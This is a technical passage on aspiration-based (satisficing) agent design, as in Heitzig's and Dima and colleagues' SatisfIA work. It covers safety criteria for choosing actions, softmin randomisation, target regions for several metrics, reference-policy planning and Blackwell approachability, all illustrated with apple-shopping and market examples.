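A low minimum doesn't guarantee a low variance, because the formula leaves out all the variation that comes from chance later in the run. On the shopping trip with a target of 2.5, the criterion favors the bus, which leaves the target at 2.5 and so has a squared deviation of zero, the lowest possible. But the bus sometimes fails, and the agent sometimes buys six apples to make up for it, so the variance of the total is 4.25. If the agent instead stays in with probability 1/6 and otherwise walks to buy three, the variance is 1.25.

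Heitzig's other two one-step criteria are attempts at safety. To steer the agent away from the ends of an action's feasible range, where it would have to minimise or maximise from then on, he scores how far the target lies from the middle. Let λ be the fraction of the way up the action's feasible range at which eₐ lies. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared extremity of aspiration is then

4(λ − 1/2)², where λ = [eₐ − L(s, a)] / [H(s, a) − L(s, a)].

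It is 0 in the middle of the range and 1 at either end. The squared extremity of change applies the same idea to the present step alone. It equals 4(μ − 1/2)², where μ is the fraction of the way from the smallest change possible in this step to the largest.

### Fourteen apples in seven days

Heitzig tests these scores on an agent whose goal is to have 14 apples at the end of a week. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, and the outcomes are deterministic. The model allows the stock to go below zero. An agent that harvested at a constant rate would harvest two apples a day.

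The squared deviation doesn't help the agent choose between actions in the first days. The agent can still reach 14 after any first move, so every action keeps the target at 14 and scores zero. If it chooses badly early on, it may have to harvest six a day at the end.

The other criteria do decide between the actions. If the agent always takes the action with the lowest score, its week looks like this:

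| Score | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Days 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity of aspiration | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the two, measured in apples | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 apple on one of the days |
| Sum of the two, each scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

In the first row, the agent has six days left after its first move. If it harvests a apples today, its feasible range runs from a − 36 to a + 36, with a in the middle. The target is 14, but a can be at most 6, so the agent harvests 6 apples today to bring the middle as close to the target as possible and have a moderate target tomorrow. It harvests six more on the second day and the last two on the third, and then lies in the grass.

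In the second row, the most moderate change is no change, so the agent idles for as long as it can. If it also idled on the fifth day, it could harvest at most 12 apples. Its under-achieving candidate is still to do nothing, with a target of 12, but its over-achieving candidate is to harvest two, which keeps the target at 14. The mixing formula gives harvesting two probability 1, and the agent must then harvest six on each of the two remaining days.

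Adding the two scores as a compromise still leaves the first day extreme, though the later days are milder. Heitzig compares the squared distances in apples. Six apples give (14 − 6)² + 6² = 100, while five give (14 − 5)² + 5² = 106.

He measures both terms in apples. If we instead put both scores on their 0-to-1 scales before adding them, we get the last row. A gap of eight apples is small relative to the half-width of 36, but a harvest of six is the daily maximum. The second term therefore dominates early in the week. The agent never harvests six, but it leaves nine of the 14 apples to the last two days. The choice of units has nothing to do with safety, yet it determines whether the agent works hardest on the first day or the last.

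Heitzig traces the failure to the fact that the scores look at one step and do not anticipate later actions. The example supports him. If the agent added up the squared changes over the whole week, the plan in each of the first two rows would cost 6² + 6² + 2² = 76, and two apples a day would cost only 7 × 2² = 28. An agent with this total as its score would find the steady plan. (Whether harvesting six apples in a day is unsafe is a separate question, which Heitzig leaves open. His point is that the criteria were supposed to prevent it.)

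### Scores that look ahead

Criteria that look ahead need a recursion of their own, worked backwards from the end of the run like the feasible ranges. For the variance of the total, the planner first computes M, the average of the squared future total. With one metric and a single target value, Dima and colleagues' equations become

M(s, a) = average over s′ of [δ² + 2δe′ + M(s′)]

variance = M(s, a) − eₐ²

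Here e′ is the target the agent would carry to s′, and M(s′) is the average of M over the actions it would then take. With a target of 2.5, an agent that arrives by bus buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. The average square is 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 36 = 15.75 at the market, so it is 2/3 × 15.75 = 10.5 for the bus. Subtracting 2.5² gives the variance of 4.25. This calculation requires the probabilities of the agent's later actions. Dima and colleagues' main procedure only draws an action, so they give a version in a supplement that computes the probabilities of all actions.

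Their first safety criterion is the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or set out to do so. The measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. The disordering potential D is 0 in terminal states. Elsewhere, with P(s′) for the probability that s′ comes next:

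D(s, a) = average over s′ of [−log P(s′) + D(s′)]

D(s) = log of the sum of exp D(s, a) over all available actions

The second line comes from finding the action probabilities p(a) of the most disruptive policy. These maximise the sum of p(a)[D(s, a) − log p(a)], subject to adding up to 1. The solution makes p(a) proportional to exp D(s, a), and substituting this into the sum gives the logarithm above.

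On the shopping trip, the agent has two choices at the market, each with a certain result, so D is log 2 both there and for walking. For the bus, D is log 3, because the bus can fail, or the agent can arrive and buy three or six, and tossing a coin at the market makes these three outcomes equally likely. For staying in, D is log 1, or 0. From home, the potential is log(2 + 3 + 1) = log 6. The most disruptive policy takes the bus half the time, walks a third of the time and otherwise stays in, so each of the six possible courses of events has probability 1/6.

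Dima and colleagues define the potential as the entropy of the future states, but their recursion also adds the entropy of the actions. The two are equal only if the agent's actions can be inferred from the states. If the agent has ten buttons that do nothing, the recursion adds log 10 for every step at which the agent can press one, although the world remains perfectly predictable. A designer can avoid this by merging actions that have the same effects.

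A more serious weakness is that the score measures unpredictability rather than harm. If the agent burns down the market, it can no longer do anything surprising there, so its disordering potential falls. The score is useful against an agent that puts itself in a position to cause chaos, but it doesn't protect against damage that is permanent and easy to foresee.

Another of Heitzig's criteria addresses that kind of damage more directly. The terminal state distance is the expected distance between the state in which the run ends and the state in which it began:

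T(s, a) = average over s′ of [distance from s′ to the initial state if s′ is terminal, otherwise T(s′)]

T(s′) averages over the actions the agent would take in s′. A burnt market is far from the initial state if the designer's measure of distance includes markets, so much of what we want the criterion to capture about harm depends on the choice of measure. The distance also includes changes that the agent did not cause. If a neighbour repaints the kitchen during the run, the agent could lower its score by painting it back.

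Dima and colleagues also propose keeping the agent close to a default policy, for instance one learned from people doing similar tasks. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums logarithms of the ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the default policy's probability:

K(s, a) = log[p̂ / π₀(a)] + average over s′ of K(s′)

Here π₀(a) is the probability of the action under the default policy. The agent's own probability of taking the action depends on the other candidates and is not yet known, so the agent uses an estimate p̂. Dima and colleagues suggest 1/(2 + d), where d is now the number of metrics, so p̂ is 1/3 for a single metric. An action that the default policy never takes has an infinite score, which rules out strange behaviour, including some that would have been better. For example, a shopper trained on people who always walk would never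 take the bus.

Finally, an agent with an imperfect model may need to learn. Dima and colleagues mention expected information gain as a criterion, one that the agent should try to raise rather than keep low. If the household is unsure how often the bus arrives, it would learn more about this each time the agent takes the bus, but not when the agent walks.

The SatisfIA project's *webppl-agents-satisfia*, a public code library, includes several of these criteria as terms with adjustable weights. It adds one for "power", the squared width of an action's feasible range, on the idea that an agent that could still bring about many different totals has more control. For the shopping trip with a target of 2.5, some of the scores are:

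| | Stay in | Walk | Take the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation of aspiration | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Variance of the total after the action | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Disordering potential | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Squared width of the feasible range | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Staying in does well on most rows, but an agent that always stays in misses its target, so it also needs to walk or take the bus some of the time. Walking is better on variance and disordering potential, and the bus is better on deviation and width. Disordering potential and width are both safety criteria meant to limit what the agent could do later, but they rank walking and the bus in opposite orders, even in a problem with only three actions.

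### Combining several scores

A designer who uses several criteria has to decide how to choose an action when they disagree. The simplest method is a weighted sum. It requires comparable units, and the apple example shows how much the result can depend on them. It also allows unlimited trade-offs, so a high enough score on one criterion can make up for a terrible score on another.

Heitzig borrows a formula from economics, where it describes how far a producer can replace one input with another. For scores Lᵢ between 0 and 1 and positive weights bᵢ that add up to 1, the combined score is

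L = 1 − [Σ bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1, L is the weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, L approaches the worst of the individual scores, and no trade-off between criteria remains. Suppose lower scores are better, and action A scores 0 and 0.9 on two equally weighted criteria while action B scores 0.5 on both. The weighted sum is 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent prefers A. With ρ = −1, L is about 0.82 for A and still 0.5 for B, so the agent prefers B. A designer can use ρ to set how bad a single score may get before the others can no longer compensate for it.

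Heitzig's other method filters the actions by one score at a time. The agent keeps only the actions whose first score lies in the lowest tenth of the span between the best and worst scores, then filters the remainder by the second score, and so on. An action removed by one filter can't return, however well it does on the other scores. The order of the filters matters a great deal. On the first day of the apple example, filtering by the extremity of change leaves eating one apple, doing nothing or harvesting one. Filtering by the extremity of aspiration leaves harvesting five or six, so whichever filter comes first removes every action the other would have kept.

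Each method ends with a list of actions and a score for each. Heitzig and Dima and colleagues both advise against simply taking the action with the lowest score. They have the agent draw at random with probabilities proportional to

exp(−β × score),

a rule known as softmin. The number β sets how strongly the score counts. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the agent comes close to always taking the best one. Heitzig applies the rule to the under-achieving and the over-achieving candidate separately, each time among the actions on the correct side of the target.

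On the shopping trip with a target of 2.5, suppose the score is the disordering potential and β = 1. For the over-achieving candidate, walking has weight 1/2 and the bus 1/3, so the agent draws walking 60 per cent of the time. For the under-achieving candidate, staying in has weight 1 and the bus 1/3, so it draws staying in 75 per cent of the time. But because the bus's own target is exactly 2.5, the mixing formula gives the bus probability 1 whenever it is one of two different candidates. The agent avoids the bus only when it draws both staying in and walking, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. It therefore takes the bus 55 per cent of the time, although the bus has the worst score of the three. Without any score it would do so 75 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 about 12 per cent. A designer who considers only how β affects the choice of candidates could easily overestimate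 its effect on what the agent does.

Choosing β is difficult when the scores have no natural scale. Heitzig suggests setting β to a fixed number η divided by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The best action is then always exp(η) times as likely as the worst. This is convenient, but the ratio stays the same however bad the worst action is. With η = ln 10, the best action is ten times as likely as the worst, whether the worst is a slightly longer walk or a disaster.

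### Does a secondary score bring optimisation back?

Replacing the goal "as many apples as possible" with "between two and three apples" achieves little if the agent then minimizes a safety score. It would again be optimizing a formula that someone wrote, which may leave something out. The target would still limit the expected number of apples, but the agent could go to extremes in everything else.

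Heitzig himself warns that a designer might combine every plausible criterion in the hope of finding the ultimate safety score and still forget an aspect of safety, which would make the score another misspecified objective. He therefore proposes using the score only to adjust the probabilities in a random choice. He makes the same argument against strictly minimising the squared deviation. Few actions may keep the target unchanged, especially late in a run, and insisting on them would leave little room for safety criteria. It would also remove all randomness from many steps, and many project members have the intuition that randomness makes an agent safer.

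One can object that softmin also solves an optimisation problem, since its probabilities minimise the average score minus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. The project's working hypotheses rule out maximising a function of the state or history of the world, but leave open whether the agent may optimise a property of its own policy, such as its randomness. This distinction is coherent, though the average score can depend on the world as much as any reward does. The entropy term is therefore what limits the agent, and the value of β determines how much.

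Suppose the agent in the apple example chooses among its 13 first-day options by softmin on the extremity of change, with the best option ten times as likely as the worst. It then does nothing, the best-scored option, with probability 15 per cent. If doing nothing turned out to be harmful in a way that the score misses, the agent would still avoid the harm 85 per cent of the time, while a strict minimiser would always cause it. The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes badly scored options even when the score is right. It has a 3 per cent chance of harvesting or eating six apples, which a strict minimiser would never do on that day. Softmin also leaves the agent short-sighted. It is as likely to eat as to harvest in the first two days, so after them it still has, on average, all 14 apples to collect and five days to do it.

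Dima and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly among adequate actions can itself be a safety measure, because a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That holds only if harmful actions are rare among the acceptable ones, which the counting argument can't establish. A project member, replying to a reader, doubted that they are rare enough and gave this as the reason for using explicit safety criteria at all. The doubt is well founded for long tasks, because an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking a harmful action at each step has a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one over a thousand steps.

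Filters seem better against harms that a designer can name and measure, since they remove the worst actions completely. The agent can then use softmin to choose among the remaining actions, which guards against harms that nobody thought of. Heitzig's filtering scheme permits this combination, though he doesn't argue for it on these grounds.

### The lack of tests

No published experiment appears to test whether any of these criteria make an agent safer. In his third post, from April 2024, Heitzig promised that the next one would introduce simple environments for testing them, but none of the five posts in his sequence does so. The November 2023 project plan, *SatisfIA*, proposed simulating the agents in gridworlds and testing hypotheses about their safety. The project's public page describes the same aim and shows no results.

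The experiments the project mentions address other questions. *Aspiration based Q learning* is about whether a learning agent can reach its target. In the main text of their paper, Dima and colleagues report simulations of their planner's setup time, along with the unquantified learning experiments. They discuss the selection criteria there but do not test them.

Existing code makes a test possible. The code library lets a user change the weight of each criterion, and PIK's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024) contains the planner for several metrics. An informative experiment would need a measure of harm that the agent does not use to score its actions, because an agent that keeps its disordering potential low will do well on disordering potential whether or not it is safe. It would also need to compare the agent with one that has the same target but chooses at random, to separate the effect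 of the criteria from that of the range. Such tests would require more training with learning agents. Dima and colleagues point out that criteria that look ahead require an additional round of learning, and that those based on entropy require the agent to learn the transition probabilities, which it does not need to meet the target.

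## Acceptable regions for several quantities at once

Most errands involve more than one quantity. A household that sends an agent out for fruit cares how many pieces it brings home and what they cost. With d evaluation metrics, a policy has d expected totals, which are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. A target set is a region of that space, and a policy meets the goal if its point lies in that set.

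### Writing a task as a region

Dima and colleagues give the example of an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most one euro each. If it buys o oranges and a apples for c euros, the target set contains all points where o and a are at least 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. Three oranges and seven apples for eight euros are as acceptable as ten apples for ten euros. The household's single wish takes three metrics to state. As before, the condition applies to averages, so an agent that buys twenty apples for twenty euros half the time and nothing the other half also meets it.

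A target set can also state how likely certain events should be. As with the trips that end with an acceptable number of apples, the designer gives each event a metric that counts 0 or 1, whose expected total is the event's probability. Suppose the first k of d events are wanted, each with probability at least α, and the others are unwanted, each with probability at most β. The target set is then a box:

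[α, 1]ᵏ × [0, β]ᵈ⁻ᵏ

If a courier should arrive by noon at least nine times in ten and damage the parcel at most one time in fifty, the acceptable region is the box [0.9, 1] × [0, 0.02]. The two events can overlap, since a parcel can arrive both on time and damaged.

### Regions and weighted sums

Designers often handle several metrics by giving each one a weight and having the agent maximise the weighted sum, but this can't express every target set. Suppose an agent goes to market on two days, and on each day buys a bag of six apples, a bag of six oranges or nothing. The household wants the two-day totals to average three to five apples and three to five oranges. The averages the agent can achieve fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 12), where the first number counts apples. For any weights, at least one corner maximises the weighted sum, and if two corners tie for the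 maximum, so does every point on the edge between them. The household's target is a square inside the triangle that touches none of its edges, so a policy that meets the target can maximise the weighted sum only if both weights are zero, in which case every policy is equally good.

Weights can fail even when the goal sets only minimums. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) describes an agent with three actions and two wanted events. The first action brings about event 1 with probability 0.6 and never event 2. The second brings about event 2 with probability 0.8 and never event 1, and the third gives each event probability 0.5. Suppose the agent needs event 1 with probability at least 0.2 and event 2 with probability at least 0.6. No single action is enough, but an even mixture of the second and third gives 0.25 and 0.65.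 Any mixture that meets the goal must include both of these actions. An agent that maximises a weighted score mixes them only if they tie for the best score, which requires weights on events 1 and 2 in the ratio 3 to 5. All mixtures of the two actions then have the same score, so maximising it does not favour the ones that meet the goal.

*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that fixed weights are enough "the scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a problem with constraints may require randomness. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which no linear combination of rewards produces the required policy. Its remedy is to let the weights change while the agent acts and to include the current weights in the state the agent observes.

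These results concern only fixed weighted sums. A planner could instead minimise another single number computed from the metrics, such as the distance between its point and the target set.

### The feasible region

The planner needed the lowest and highest expected totals when there was one metric, but with several metrics, having these for each one separately isn't enough. On the two market days, the agent can average 9 apples or 9 oranges but not both, because it can carry home at most 12 pieces of fruit.

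The planner calculates the feasible region backward, as it does the feasible range, but with sets in place of numbers. For an action, it takes the region of each possible next state, shifts it by the change in the metrics during the transition to that state, and averages the shifted regions, weighted by the probabilities of the next states. The average of two regions contains the average of every pair of points with one point from each region. A state's region contains all mixtures of its actions' regions.

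The result is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, like a cut gem. It is convex because the agent can mix any two policies. Dima and colleagues prove that every corner comes from a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. A finite model has finitely many such policies, so the polytope has finitely many corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a counting argument for the related case of long-run averages. With n states and m actions, a policy corresponds to nm numbers, the shares of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. These shares must satisfy n independent equations, so at most n of them are positive at a corner, which leaves one action for each state the agent visits.

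Convexity depends on the agent being able to randomise. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the value vectors of policies satisfying a set of safety limits also form a convex polytope, and note that the proof requires random policies. They leave open the case of agents that are not allowed to randomise, for which the analysis is very different.

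Computing the polytope exactly can take a very long time. Etessami and colleagues construct models with n states and just two wanted events in which the number of corners grows faster than any fixed power of n. These models are based on layered graphs without cycles, so ruling out cycles doesn't avoid the problem. Checking a single point takes much less time. Given a minimum probability for each event, their algorithm decides whether any policy meets all the minimums, and finds one if so, in time polynomial in the size of the model. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. They can also approximate the trade-off curve to within a factor of 1 + ε, in time polynomial in the model's size and 1/ε. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) replaces the single large linear programme with a series of weighted-sum problems,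 each of which yields another piece of the curve, and handles models more than ten times larger.

These methods can determine whether a goal is feasible and produce a policy for the agent. But a planner that chooses among acceptable actions as it goes needs the feasible region for every state it reaches, not only for the starting state.

### Reference policies

To avoid computing the polytope, Dima and colleagues choose d + 1 fixed policies, called reference policies, and compute the expected future totals of each one in every state. In a given state, these d + 1 points are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Every point in the simplex is feasible because the agent can reach it by mixing the reference policies. The planner therefore stores only d + 1 points for each state, whereas the polytope's list of corners may be enormous. However,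 it ignores any feasible points outside the simplex.

The simplex in the initial state has to overlap the target set. To arrange this, the planner first picks a feasible point x in the target set and then looks for policies whose points surround it:

1. It chooses a direction, at random the first time.
2. It works backwards through the model. In each state it picks the action whose expected future totals, less a share of x that depends on the time remaining, point most nearly in that direction.
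3. It calculates where the resulting policy lands and checks whether the points found so far surround x. If they do, a linear programme picks out d + 1 of them that are enough, and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, it takes the directions from all the points found so far towards x, averages them, and starts again with this average as the new direction.

Dima and colleagues write that their agent never combines its metrics into a single value. This is true of its decisions, but the search scores actions by a single number that measures how well they fit a direction. The planner uses the resulting policies only to find out what is possible, as it does with the highest and lowest totals in the one-metric case.

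### One decision, step by step

The agent arrives in a state with a target set that lies inside the state's simplex. Let x now be the centre of that set, which is the average of its corners. The agent then does the following:

1. For each corner of the state's simplex, it draws a line from x to the corner and lists the actions whose own simplices the line meets. The list always includes the action that the corner's reference policy would take.
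2. It picks one action from each list, and one more, the free candidate, from all available actions. The designer's selection criterion applies here.
3. For each candidate, it slides a copy of the target set into that action's simplex. It moves the copy towards the corner, or, for the free candidate, towards the centre of the action's simplex, and shrinks it if it would not fit otherwise.
4. A linear programme finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the mixture of the copies inside the target set and make the free candidate as likely as possible.
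5. The agent draws a candidate, carries it out, observes the next state and moves the copy into that state's simplex.

Step 4 always has a solution because x lies inside the simplex, so shifts towards the different corners can cancel out.

Over the two market days, three natural reference policies are buying nothing, buying apples on both days and buying oranges on both days. Their points are the corners of the triangle, so the simplex covers the whole feasible region. The target set is the square from 3 to 5 in each direction, centred at (4, 4). If the agent buys nothing on the first day, its feasible triangle has corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). Buying apples instead shifts this triangle six units to the right, and buying oranges shifts it six units up.

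Suppose the agent would like to buy apples first. If it keeps the square at full size, the copies end up here:

| First day | Apples over both days | Oranges over both days | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 3/11 |
| Buy apples | 6 to 8 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 4/11 |
| Buy oranges | 1.5 to 3.5 | 6 to 8 | 4/11 |

The lower limits for apples average (3 × 1 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 1.5)/11 = 3 and the upper limits average 5. The averages for oranges are the same. If the agent draws apples, it has six in its bag, so its target on the second day is 0 to 2 apples and 1.5 to 3.5 oranges. It then buys more apples with probability at most 1/3 and oranges with probability between 1/4 and 7/12, and any such choice is acceptable.

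As with a single metric, the agent can trade later freedom for a better chance of taking the action it wants now:

| Width of the square carried to day two | Highest probability of buying apples first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 1.41 | 43% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 0 | 67% |

The second row follows the shrinking schedule that Dima and colleagues suggest. With T steps left, the schedule multiplies every width by at most (1 − 1/T)^(1/d), so that the volume of the target set, rather than its width, falls by equal amounts at each step.

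### When chance picks the next state

In the market example, the next state is certain, so the agent only has to subtract the fruit already in its bag. When the next state is uncertain, each possible next state needs its own target set, and the average of these sets must fall inside the set the agent chose for the action. The agent can easily pass on a single point by writing it as a weighted average of the corners of the action's simplex and applying the same weights to the corners of the next state's simplex.

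*[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, an early sketch of the method from the SatisfIA project, applies this rule to the whole region. With several metrics, that can break the guarantee. Suppose the agent's target after an action is exactly 2 apples and between 1 and 3 oranges, and a coin toss determines the next state. After heads, the reference policies that bring more oranges also bring more apples, and the rule turns the point (2, 3) into (3, 3) and (2, 1) into (1, 1). After tails, more oranges mean fewer apples, so (2, 3) becomes (1, 3) and (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). Each original point is still the average of its two new points. But an agent that may choose any point in its region could choose (3, 3) after heads and (3, 1) after tails, and so average 3 apples instead of 2. This can't happen with one metric, where the same reference policy has the higher value in every state.

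The published algorithm therefore applies the rule only to the centre of the set, then moves a copy of the set there and shrinks it if necessary. Cutting off the part that doesn't fit takes almost no computation with one metric, but with d metrics each cut can add up to d + 1 faces. A square could have 34 sides after ten cuts, and in higher dimensions the number of corners can grow much faster, so Dima and colleagues expect cutting to be slower. They haven't analysed this formally.

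### Proved and conjectured costs

If the model is correct and the target set starts inside the simplex, the expected totals provably end up in the target set whichever candidates the agent picks.

Dima and colleagues also prove bounds on the computing time for each decision. If the target set is a simplex, the time to choose an action is at most proportional to d⁴ times the number of actions, and the time to pass the target on is at most proportional to d³. Both times grow with the numerical precision required, but neither depends on the number of states. Preparation time does depend on it, but for a given set of reference policies it is still proportional to the number of possible transitions, as with one metric.

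For other shapes, the bounds depend on how many corners the target set has. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so the proven bound is not polynomial in d for goals stated as event probabilities. With ten events, the box has 1,024 corners, while a simplex has 11. This dependence seems avoidable, because to check that a box lies inside a simplex, the planner only needs to check the box's furthest corner in the direction of each face of the simplex.

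However, no one has proved a bound on the number of policies the planner must try before it has surrounded x. Dima and colleagues conjecture that this number grows on average in proportion to d, at least in well-behaved random environments. They support the conjecture with a calculation and simulations.

The calculation assumes that the policies' points lie in uniformly random directions from x. The expected number of policies needed to surround x is then exactly 2d + 1. J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 that the probability that k random points fail to surround x equals the probability that k − 1 tosses of a fair coin show fewer than d heads. It takes 2d tosses on average to get d heads, and the number of policies is one more than the number of tosses.

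The simulations used random trees with ten steps. Every state had two actions, every action had two possible outcomes, and each metric changed by a random amount between 0 and 1 at each step. In 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, the average number of tries was always below 2d + 1. However, the target point was 5 in every metric, which is about the total an agent would average over ten steps if it ignored the metrics. This point is near the middle of the feasible region, where it should be easy to surround. The search might take much longer for a point near the edge, which has few policies on its far side, but the simulations did not test this.

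The search also depends on the units, because it works with angles. If the designer measures cost in cents instead of euros, the planner may find different reference policies. The choice of units doesn't affect the rest of the algorithm, apart from some selection criteria such as variance.

### Known models, no cycles, convex sets

The planner needs a known, finite model without cycles. Including the time in the state removes cycles but multiplies the number of states. For example, a model of a building with 100 rooms grows from 100 states to 5,000 if the task lasts 50 steps.

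The target set must also be convex. In the original shopping trip, the agent can bring home anything from zero to six apples on average. Suppose the household will accept an average of 0 to 1 apple or of 5 to 6, because it wants either no more than a snack or enough for a pie. Staying in gives 0 and walking to buy six gives 6, both acceptable. But an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them averages 3, which is in neither range.

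The same thing can happen without a deliberate coin toss. If chance determines which of two stalls is open and the agent applies both ranges at each stall, it may aim for 1 apple at the first and 5 at the second. Both aims are acceptable, but the average is again 3. In a convex set, the average of any two acceptable points is also acceptable, so the agent can choose separately in each state.

Two separate ranges are still usable if the agent commits to one of them before the run. Since a policy has only one expected total, any policy that meets the combined goal falls in one range or the other, and the planner can simply try each in turn. The number of attempts grows quickly, though. With two ranges for each of ten metrics, there are 1,024 boxes to try. (Separate ranges are less of a problem when every actual result has to be acceptable, because then nothing is averaged.)

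### Learning to reach a target set

Miryoosefi and colleagues also aim for expected totals in a convex set, but their agent learns by trial and error and needs no model. It may also revisit states, because measurements count for less the later they come, which keeps the totals finite. Their method, APPROPO, repeats a loop:

1. A component called the learner assigns a weight to each measurement.
2. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the weighted sum.
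3. The agent runs the policy to estimate its expected measurements.
4. The learner adjusts the weights to penalise the directions in which the policies so far miss the target set.

The final result is the lottery over all the trained policies described earlier. In an older and simpler version of the loop, the weights at each round point from the average of all policies so far to the nearest point of the target set. In the example of the two market days, suppose the first policy buys nothing. The nearest acceptable point to (0, 0) is (3, 3), so apples and oranges get equal weight, and the next policy might buy apples on both days. The average is now (6, 0) and the nearest acceptable point is (5, 3), so each apple counts −1 and each orange 3. The third policy buys oranges on both days, which brings the average to (4, 4), the middle of the square, although none of the three policies meets the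 goal by itself.

Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the distance between the lottery's expected measurements and the target set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most a constant divided by √T, plus the errors made in training and estimation. More rounds don't shrink those errors, so the bound stays above zero if the training algorithm always returns policies somewhat worse than the best. They prove this first for convex cones, which are convex sets that contain every positive multiple of each of their points, and then for any closed and bounded convex set by adding an artificial, constant measurement.

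In their experiment, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a small grid with a probability of hitting a rock of at most 0.2 and a reward of at least −0.17. They compared APPROPO with RCPO, a method that adjusts penalty weights during training and can only limit each measurement separately. Both met the safety limit and reached similar rewards after about 8,000 steps. APPROPO could also require the rover's visits to be spread almost evenly over part of the grid, which RCPO couldn't do. This requirement takes one measurement per square and a round target set, because it limits the distance from an even distribution. The reward limit was slightly below what RCPO had already achieved, so the experiment doesn't show how either method performs when the target is hard to reach.

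Dima and colleagues suggest that a learning version of their algorithm could be much faster than APPROPO, which may need a number of training runs proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of the target. If their conjecture is right, reference policies for three metrics would take about seven runs. But this compares a proven upper bound for APPROPO with a conjectured average for their algorithm.

### Approachability

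The rule of aiming at the nearest acceptable point comes from the mathematician David Blackwell, who proved his approachability theorem in 1956. The theorem concerns a repeated game against an opponent in which each round's payoff is a vector. When the payoff is a single number that the player wants to keep below some limit, the player can either guarantee this in one round or not at all. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) points out that with two or more numbers, a guarantee for one round may be impossible, so the theorem requires only that the average payoff approach the target set over time.

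For example, a baker decides each day whether to make one loaf or none, before knowing whether a customer will come. Baking nothing guarantees that no loaf is left over, and baking a loaf guarantees that no customer leaves empty-handed, but neither choice guarantees both for a single day. If she bakes exactly when a customer came the day before, the average number of loaves approaches the average number of customers, whatever the customers do. A target range for one quantity also combines two requirements, since the total must be neither too low nor too high.

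Under the theorem, as stated in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025), a player can approach a closed convex set if and only if, for every action of the opponent, the player has some response that puts the payoff in the set. The player can approach the set without knowing the opponent's action in advance. The baker meets the condition because she would know what to do if she knew whether a customer was coming. According to *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025), the distance to the set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T under Blackwell's rule, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

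This guarantee covers actual payoffs and holds against a hostile opponent, while a planner's guarantee covers expected totals under a known model. But approachability applies only to a long-run average, not to any particular day. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026) studies players who do better when the opponent turns out to use only some of the possible actions. Their average payoff then approaches a smaller set.

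*An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025) applies Blackwell's rule to problems where the state varies continuously. Earlier learning methods changed the weights whenever the system returned to one particular state, but a room, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same temperature and humidity. The agent in this paper changes the weights when the system re-enters a region of states, after a minimum number of steps.

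They tested it on a simulated room with a heat pump for 180 days, with weather and occupancy chosen to make the task difficult. The target set limited three averages: deviation from the comfortable temperature band to 0.5 degrees, deviation from the humidity band to 0.03, and cost to 0.20 euros an hour. The agent came closest of the five methods, at 0.524 degrees, 0.029 and 0.207 euros, but narrowly missed the temperature and cost limits. Its average distance from the target set was 0.064, compared with 0.116 for fixed equal weights and 0.316 for a method that treats cost and humidity as constraints.

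A simple thermostat was the cheapest method and the best at keeping the temperature comfortable, but its distance from the target set was 3.2. It missed only the humidity limit, by 0.16, which the distance formula multiplies by 20. So "closest to the target set" depends heavily on how a designer scales the metrics. A second test showed a practical advantage of target sets. After 120 days, Misra and colleagues gave the agent a stricter comfort limit and a larger budget, and it moved towards the new set without retuning, though it did not reach it.

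Other recent work deals with what happens during learning. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that many earlier methods for convex constraints work only in small models, or give guarantees for the average of all policies tried but not the last one. APPROPO's guarantee, too, covers the final lottery and doesn't limit how many rocks the rover hits while it learns.

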